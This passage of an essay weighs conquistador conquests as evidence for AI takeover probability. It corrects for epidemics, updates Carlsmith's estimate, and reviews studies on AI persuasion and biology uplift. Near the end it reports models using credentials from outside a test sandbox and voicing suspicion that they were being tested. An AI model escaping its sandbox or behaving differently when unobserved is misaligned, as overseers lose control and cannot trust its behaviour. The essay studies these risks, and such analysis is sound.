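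The finding fits poorly with the lesson about modest advantages, because it suggests that the Europeans' success depended on how far ahead they were. They could overwhelm societies without steel early on, but where their lead was small, they had to wait centuries or never succeeded. The Ottoman Empire, China, Japan and Korea, all near the technological frontier in 1500, never became European colonies.

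The study by Ertan and colleagues does not settle the argument about epidemics, though, because it includes no measure of epidemics among the people being colonized. Its measure of disease is the local risk of malaria, which reflects how dangerous a place was for Europeans. The study found that a harsher disease environment delayed colonization but had no significant effect on whether it eventually happened, which fits the history of tropical Africa. The measures of early development may partly stand in for a measure of epidemics, because places with a long history of farming, cities and states were mostly in Europe and Asia, where people had lived with smallpox and measles for many generations. If those places resisted conquest better, the study cannot show whether the reason was their weapons and governments or their immunity.

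Using countries as the unit of analysis also hides failed expeditions. A country counts as colonized if a European power eventually took it, however many earlier attempts failed. In such a count, Sri Lanka is a colony because Britain took Kandy in 1815, more than two centuries after the Portuguese lost their first army there. The study therefore shows which places Europeans, backed by the resources of whole states, came to rule during a period of more than four centuries. It does not show how likely any single expedition was to succeed.

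## How to correct AI takeover estimates that rest on conquests

The catalogue of expeditions is too small to give a success rate that could be applied to AI. But some forecasters have already raised their estimates of AI takeover because of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and they need a way to remove the part of that increase that is due to epidemics. They can drop the epidemic-aided conquests, give them less weight, or count them only in scenarios where an AI has something equivalent to a disease advantage.

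### Dropping, discounting and splitting

The simplest correction is to drop the cases where an epidemic helped the conquerors. This assumes that an AI would have no disease advantage, and that a conquest with an epidemic is no evidence about conquests without one. In the earlier model, where one in five expeditions meets an epidemic that multiplies the expedition's strength by ten, dropping these cases lowers the success rate at 1,000 to 1 from 11.8 per cent to 2.3 per cent, which is the true rate for expeditions without an epidemic.

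With real cases, a forecaster who drops victories helped by epidemics has to drop the epidemic-struck failures too. The attackers won nine of the catalogue's 17 targets, or 53 per cent. Removing only Mexico and Peru, the two best-known victories, leaves seven wins in 15, or 47 per cent. But epidemics also struck in Yucatán, in Chile and apparently in a chiefdom on de Soto's route, and the catalogue counts Chile and de Soto's expedition as failures. Removing all five leaves six wins in 12, or 50 per cent. Removing the famous victories but keeping the epidemic-struck failures is selecting on the outcome again, this time in a way that makes conquest look harder.

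Dropping the conquests affected by epidemics leaves few victories against long odds. Apart from Quesada's conquest of the Muisca, where the size of the defending army comes from boastful chronicles, the longest odds left are at Malacca, where the attackers were outnumbered by at most 29 to one. Dropping all of Mexico also discards the year before smallpox reached the capital. A forecaster could keep that year as a separate case, which began with spectacular success and ended with the Spanish routed.

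Discounting keeps every case but gives less weight to conquests that an epidemic aided. It works only if the forecaster can judge how much of each victory the epidemic explains, and her choice of weights can hide a bias toward the conclusion she wanted. In 2020, Kokotajlo and Barnett would have chosen very different weights from much the same facts.

The model gives some guidance on how the weight should vary. Suppose the forecaster is deciding whether small expeditions have an average advantage of 100 to 1, as in the model, or about 300 to 1. She then learns that an expedition won at 1,000 to 1.

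| Strength the epidemic took from the defenders | Chance of winning if the average advantage is 100 to 1 | Chance if it is about 300 to 1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 |
| 50% | 8.1% | 34.5% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the chance of the evidence on one view divided by its chance on the other. A win without an epidemic is seven times as likely if small expeditions are strong, so it should change her mind a lot. A win after a catastrophic epidemic is nearly certain either way, so it should not change her mind. These ratios also assume that she picked the expedition before she knew how it ended. If she went looking for winners, she was likely to find one whichever view is right, and every ratio moves towards 1.

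A forecaster can split the forecast, using the epidemic-aided conquests for scenarios in which an AI has an equivalent of a disease advantage and the other conquests for the rest. She estimates the chance of such an advantage, works out the AI's prospects with and without it, and averages the two, weighted by that chance. This assumes that she can say what would count as an equivalent. An engineered pathogen would, and so might an attack on computer networks that crippled hospitals and armies while the AI's own machines kept running. If she stretches the term to cover any large advantage, it loses its meaning, as "chaos" threatened to in the 2020 dispute.

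With the model's tenfold epidemic at 1,000 to 1, the averages come out as follows.

| Chance that the attacker has a disease advantage | Overall chance of winning | Share of wins that depend on the disease advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | none |
| 5% | 4.7% | 54% |
| 20% | 11.8% | 85% |
| 50% | 26% | 96% |

The 20 per cent row is the uncorrected success rate from the model's history, in which one expedition in five met an epidemic. Anyone who applies the raw record of conquest to AI implicitly assumes that an AI is as likely to have a disease advantage as a past expedition was, which few people would assume deliberately.

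Splitting is the best of the three for estimating AI takeover because it makes this assumption explicit. Its drawback is that it gives up on getting the whole estimate from history, since past conquests don't show how likely an AI is to have such an advantage. Discounting remains useful for cases like Peru, where nobody is sure that smallpox had arrived. Dropping suits the narrower purpose of testing Kokotajlo's claim that modest advantages are enough.

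### How large the error is

The error in the uncorrected rate depends on the size of the epidemic. An epidemic that halves the defenders' strength doubles the attackers' relative strength, so attackers facing odds of 1,000 to 1 need an advantage of only 500 to 1 of their own. About 8.1 per cent of the model's expeditions have an advantage that large. If one expedition in five meets such an epidemic, the success rate over all attempts is a fifth of 8.1 plus four-fifths of 2.3 (the rate without an epidemic), or 3.4 per cent.

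| Strength the epidemic takes from the defenders | Success rate over all attempts | Success rate without an epidemic | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.3% | about 1.5 times |
| 90% | 11.8% | 2.3% | about 5 times |
| 99.9% | 21.8% | 2.3% | about 10 times |

Kokotajlo and Barnett defended the two larger sizes for a society that had lost nine-tenths of its people. The smallest corresponds to the worst death toll that McCaa thinks possible for central Mexico in 1520. If a quarter of the people died, the lowest toll the conquistador Vázquez de Tapia thought possible, and strength fell in proportion to population, the overstatement would be only about 1.15 times. It would be about 1.4 times if the epidemic improved Cortés's odds by a factor of 1.8, the largest improvement that unequal deaths among Aztecs and allies could plausibly have caused. The estimate from Mexico therefore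 needs only a small correction, unless the death of Cuitlahuac and the disorder after it weakened the Aztecs far more than the loss of warriors did, as Barnett's argument about broken chains of command implies.

In this model, the error cannot grow much beyond a factor of ten, because four in five expeditions never encounter an epidemic and so get no help from one. If half of all expeditions encountered one, the limit would be a factor of about 22.

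How heavily the force is outnumbered matters even more than the epidemic. With the tenfold epidemic, the uncorrected rate overstates the chance of winning without the epidemic's help by a factor of 1.2 at 100 to 1 and by more than 100 at 10,000 to 1. Somebody who uses the conquests only to argue that a force can beat an enemy 20 times its size can almost ignore the epidemics, but somebody who reasons from Kokotajlo's figure of 10,000 to 1 needs to correct for them.

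Dividing a takeover probability by one of these factors would be a mistake, because they measure the error in a success rate for expeditions, and Carlsmith did not get his 40 per cent from expeditions. That figure is his estimate of the probability that humanity permanently loses power once AI systems have sought it and done great damage. The correction applies to how far the conquests should change that estimate.

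### Updating from 40 per cent

The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update her estimate. She converts her starting probability into odds (40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3), multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and converts the result back into a probability. The likelihood ratios below are invented, because nobody has the data to calculate real ones.

Suppose she thinks each of Kokotajlo's three precedents doubles the odds that an AI's bid for power would succeed. Three doublings multiply the odds by eight, from 2 to 3 up to 16 to 3, a probability of 84 per cent.

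Suppose she corrects for disease and gives Cortés and Pizarro a ratio of 1.2 each. She gives Afonso 1.5. His ratio is higher because no epidemic helped him, but it is below 2 because he took ports with yearly reinforcements from Lisbon and because Kokotajlo found him by looking for conquerors. The three ratios multiply to 2.16, which raises her estimate from 40 to 59 per cent.

That estimate is still too high, because multiplying the ratios treats the cases as independent. Pizarro learned from Cortés and copied his seizure of the emperor, so Pizarro's success partly repeats the same evidence. If it adds nothing once Cortés is counted, the estimate falls to 55 per cent. All three men also came from neighbouring kingdoms with similar weapons in the same generation. If the forecaster treats them as a single observation with a ratio of 1.5, she gets 50 per cent.

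She has also counted only successful expeditions. An expedition that was well placed to succeed but failed is evidence too, with a ratio below 1. De Soto, Barreto and Lopes de Sousa all set out with more men than Cortés and failed. If each of these failures is given a ratio of 0.8, her estimate falls from 59 to 42 per cent.

| What the forecaster counts | Combined ratio | Estimate, starting from 40% | Result of Carlsmith's whole chain |
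|---|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 1 | 40% | 5.1% |
| Three precedents, each doubling the odds | 8 | 84% | 10.8% |
| Ratios of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5 | 2.16 | 59% | 7.6% |
| The same, with nothing for Pizarro | 1.8 | 55% | 7.0% |
| All three as one observation | 1.5 | 50% | 6.4% |
| Ratios of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.5, and three failures at 0.8 | 1.1 | 42% | 5.5% |

The last column puts each estimate into Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities and keeps his 2021 values for the other five. The disease correction lowers the overall figure by about three percentage points, and adding the three failures lowers it by about two more. Correcting for epidemics can at most cancel the rise from 40 per cent, but enough failures could push the estimate below 40 per cent.

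Kokotajlo put this step at 95 per cent. For the conquests alone to raise the estimate from 40 to 95 per cent, their combined ratio would have to be about 28, equivalent to three independent precedents that each roughly triple the odds. This does not refute his figure, because he had other reasons for it, but it shows how strong the evidence from the conquests would have to be to explain the difference between the two men's estimates.

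Another reason to keep the ratios small is that most people who estimate AI risk heard about Cortés at school and may already have had his conquest in mind when they chose their starting number. Updating on it again would then count it twice.

### If an AI could cause its own epidemic

These corrections assume that an AI could not count on an epidemic, but Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that an AI might arrange a pandemic just before trying to take over. An AI that could do this would be in a better position than Cortés, who did not plan the outbreak that helped him and could not control whom it killed. If this is a realistic prospect, excluding the epidemic-aided conquests makes the takeover estimate too low.

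In the splitting table, when an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of a disease advantage, more than half of its wins at 1,000 to 1 still depend on that advantage. The selection effect that makes epidemics common in a list of dramatic conquests would therefore also make them common in a list of imagined AI takeovers, even if an epidemic were unlikely in any given attempt.

Still, the comparison with smallpox overstates the attacker's advantage. Computers cannot catch a disease, but an AI would need people to run power stations, repair equipment and make chips, at least until machines could do all of that. In Mexico, smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies along with their enemies, and Cortés won partly because enough allies survived. An AI that depended on human labour would likewise lose workers to any pathogen that spread widely.

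Whether AI systems could cause such an epidemic is a separate question, and most of the public evidence concerns how much they can help people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked on laboratory tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to work with viruses. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

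So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards. Pooling results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them were changing quickly.

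Later work supports that warning. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. So the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and models released in 2026 give more accurate advice. But nobody has published a comparable trial with those models, so we don't know how much they would help novices in practice.

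Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests each new model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In June, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and called this a much less clear decision than for earlier models. Anthropic came to the same view of Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

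According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 had still not reached the higher threshold in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the public version blocks most biology research requests and that organizations must apply for access to the less restricted one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have changed it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's judgment depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Mowshowitz's complaint is reasonable, because a company deciding whether its own product is dangerous has an interest in the answer.

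This evidence doesn't measure what an AI would do by itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. The known cases involve people, such as the scientists in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026), whom the company said it had blocked because their use of its models could have supported weapons development. The evidence makes it hard to set the chance of an AI-made epidemic at zero, but it doesn't provide a number for the splitting table.

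Some people would leave that number out of a takeover estimate because they consider engineered pandemics a separate risk with its own estimate. Barnett argued for something like this in 2020. Anthropic also divides the subject this way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misaligned AI with an overall assessment of that risk, and an earlier report has a separate chapter and assessment for novel chemical and biological weapons. This division prevents double counting, because a forecaster who includes pandemic risk in both estimates and then adds them counts some catastrophes twice.

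But estimates should separate human misuse from an AI's own bid for power, rather than pandemics from everything else. The risk that a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help belongs in an estimate of misuse, not of AI takeover. If a misaligned system uses a pathogen to take power from humans, the pathogen is one of its means, as cyberattacks or propaganda might be. Carlsmith listed bioweapons among the things such a system might build, so his 40 per cent must already cover that possibility. Counting it elsewhere would mean lowering his figure, and nobody has worked out by how much.

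### Measuring the advantages directly

In 2020, no AI could out-argue skilled people or break into computer systems without help, so Kokotajlo used the conquests as a substitute for direct evidence of what a modest edge in technology and cunning might do. Researchers can now measure some of these advantages in AI systems.

Persuasion is the best example, because Kokotajlo thought practised diplomacy was the missing explanation for the conquistadors' success. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat unrelated to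 politics.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, while AI moved it by 13.9 on average across the first two experiments. None of the 275 people in those two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. A group of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they moved opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

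The models' advantage came mostly from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the last experiment, AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give money. Volunteers could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an ordinary chat, talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

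This study is better evidence about AI's cunning than the history of Mexico is. The researchers counted every conversation, including those that changed nobody's mind, so they could calculate a success rate. Lists of conquerors don't allow this because they leave out the failures. The researchers also gave both sides the same task and audience, whereas nobody can rerun Cortés's meeting with the Tlaxcalans using a less talented diplomat.

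But persuading volunteers on a survey site is very different from recruiting an army. The Tlaxcalans risked their lives for Cortés and stayed with him after the Aztecs had driven him out of the capital. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. An AI that talked to the same people every day might keep their support for longer, but the experiments did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade, and that those people may not be willing to talk for 15 minutes.

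There are now measurements for other parts of Kokotajlo's analogy too. He listed cyberwarfare among the abilities that might be enough for an AI to take over. Help Net Security reports that in a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 software flaws that other people had already published. Kokotajlo also imagined an AI breaking out of its training environment. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and the models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

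The sandbox figures measure willingness more than ability, and unlike the chronicles of the conquests, they can be skewed by the subjects' suspicion that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its public version voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, so the low figure is less reassuring than it looks.

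Direct measurement can therefore replace only part of the evidence that the conquests were meant to provide. It can show how large an AI's advantage is in persuasion or hacking, but not yet whether an advantage of that size would be enough to take power from people who are fighting back. Kokotajlo could say that the conquests by Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso provide that evidence. But claims about what is enough to win are the kind that a list of winners distorts most. A contest in which some teams have AI advisers and others don't, with every defeat recorded, would come closer to the war he imagined between advised and unadvised humans.

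The conquests deserve very little weight where there is a direct measurement. A forecaster who has read the persuasion experiments learns almost nothing more about AI's skill at diplomacy from Pizarro. She might still give the conquests some weight as evidence of how advantages combine, or of how quickly a society can lose control once its leaders are captured. Both matter to Carlsmith's question, and experiments on today's models can't settle either for the more capable systems he had in mind.

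### The view that no reference class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object even to a corrected estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that inferring a probability from past events requires a reference class of similar events, and that an existential catastrophe caused by AI has none. Insurers can price car insurance because next year's accidents will happen in much the same way as last year's. With AI, forecasters choose the comparison by intuition, so a probability based on past events is no more reliable than that intuition.

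Much of the evidence on conquests supports using wide ranges in these estimates. The weaker side won between 12 and 51 per cent of lopsided wars, depending on the half-century, and the small forces in the catalogue took 53 per cent of their targets. Reclassifying two doubtful epidemics changed whether disease seemed to matter at all. Even the force ratio, the most basic figure in the comparison, has no clear meaning for AI. A system might start on a few servers and later run a great many copies of itself, whereas Cortés could add to his army only by persuading people to join it. It is also unclear whether to count copies, computing power, money or the people who follow the system's advice.

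The objection is strong against claims about frequency, but weaker as a reply to Kokotajlo's case against the general rule that a conqueror must be more powerful than everyone else combined. That rule has to hold for sixteenth-century Spaniards as well as for AI, so a clear exception among the Spaniards would count against it, however little they resemble a computer program. Cortés probably isn't a clear exception, given the size of his coalition by the end, but historians of Mexico can investigate that.

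The objection also applies to people who find AI takeover unlikely. If past cases are too different from AI takeover to raise an estimate, they can't lower one either. The China Argument and Aschenbrenner's version of it both use a present-day state as their comparison. Carlsmith granted that the absence of any world conqueror so far needs explaining, which is also an inference from history.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that resemblance is a matter of degree, which leaves room for a modest use of history. A forecaster can try several reference classes and compare the answers. If one gives 12 per cent and another 53 per cent, history does not settle the probability, and a wide range is more honest than either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise probabilities that come from no reference class, because they do not trust forecasters' unaided judgement on such questions either. Carlsmith's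 40 per cent and Kokotajlo's 95 per cent are both judgements of that sort.
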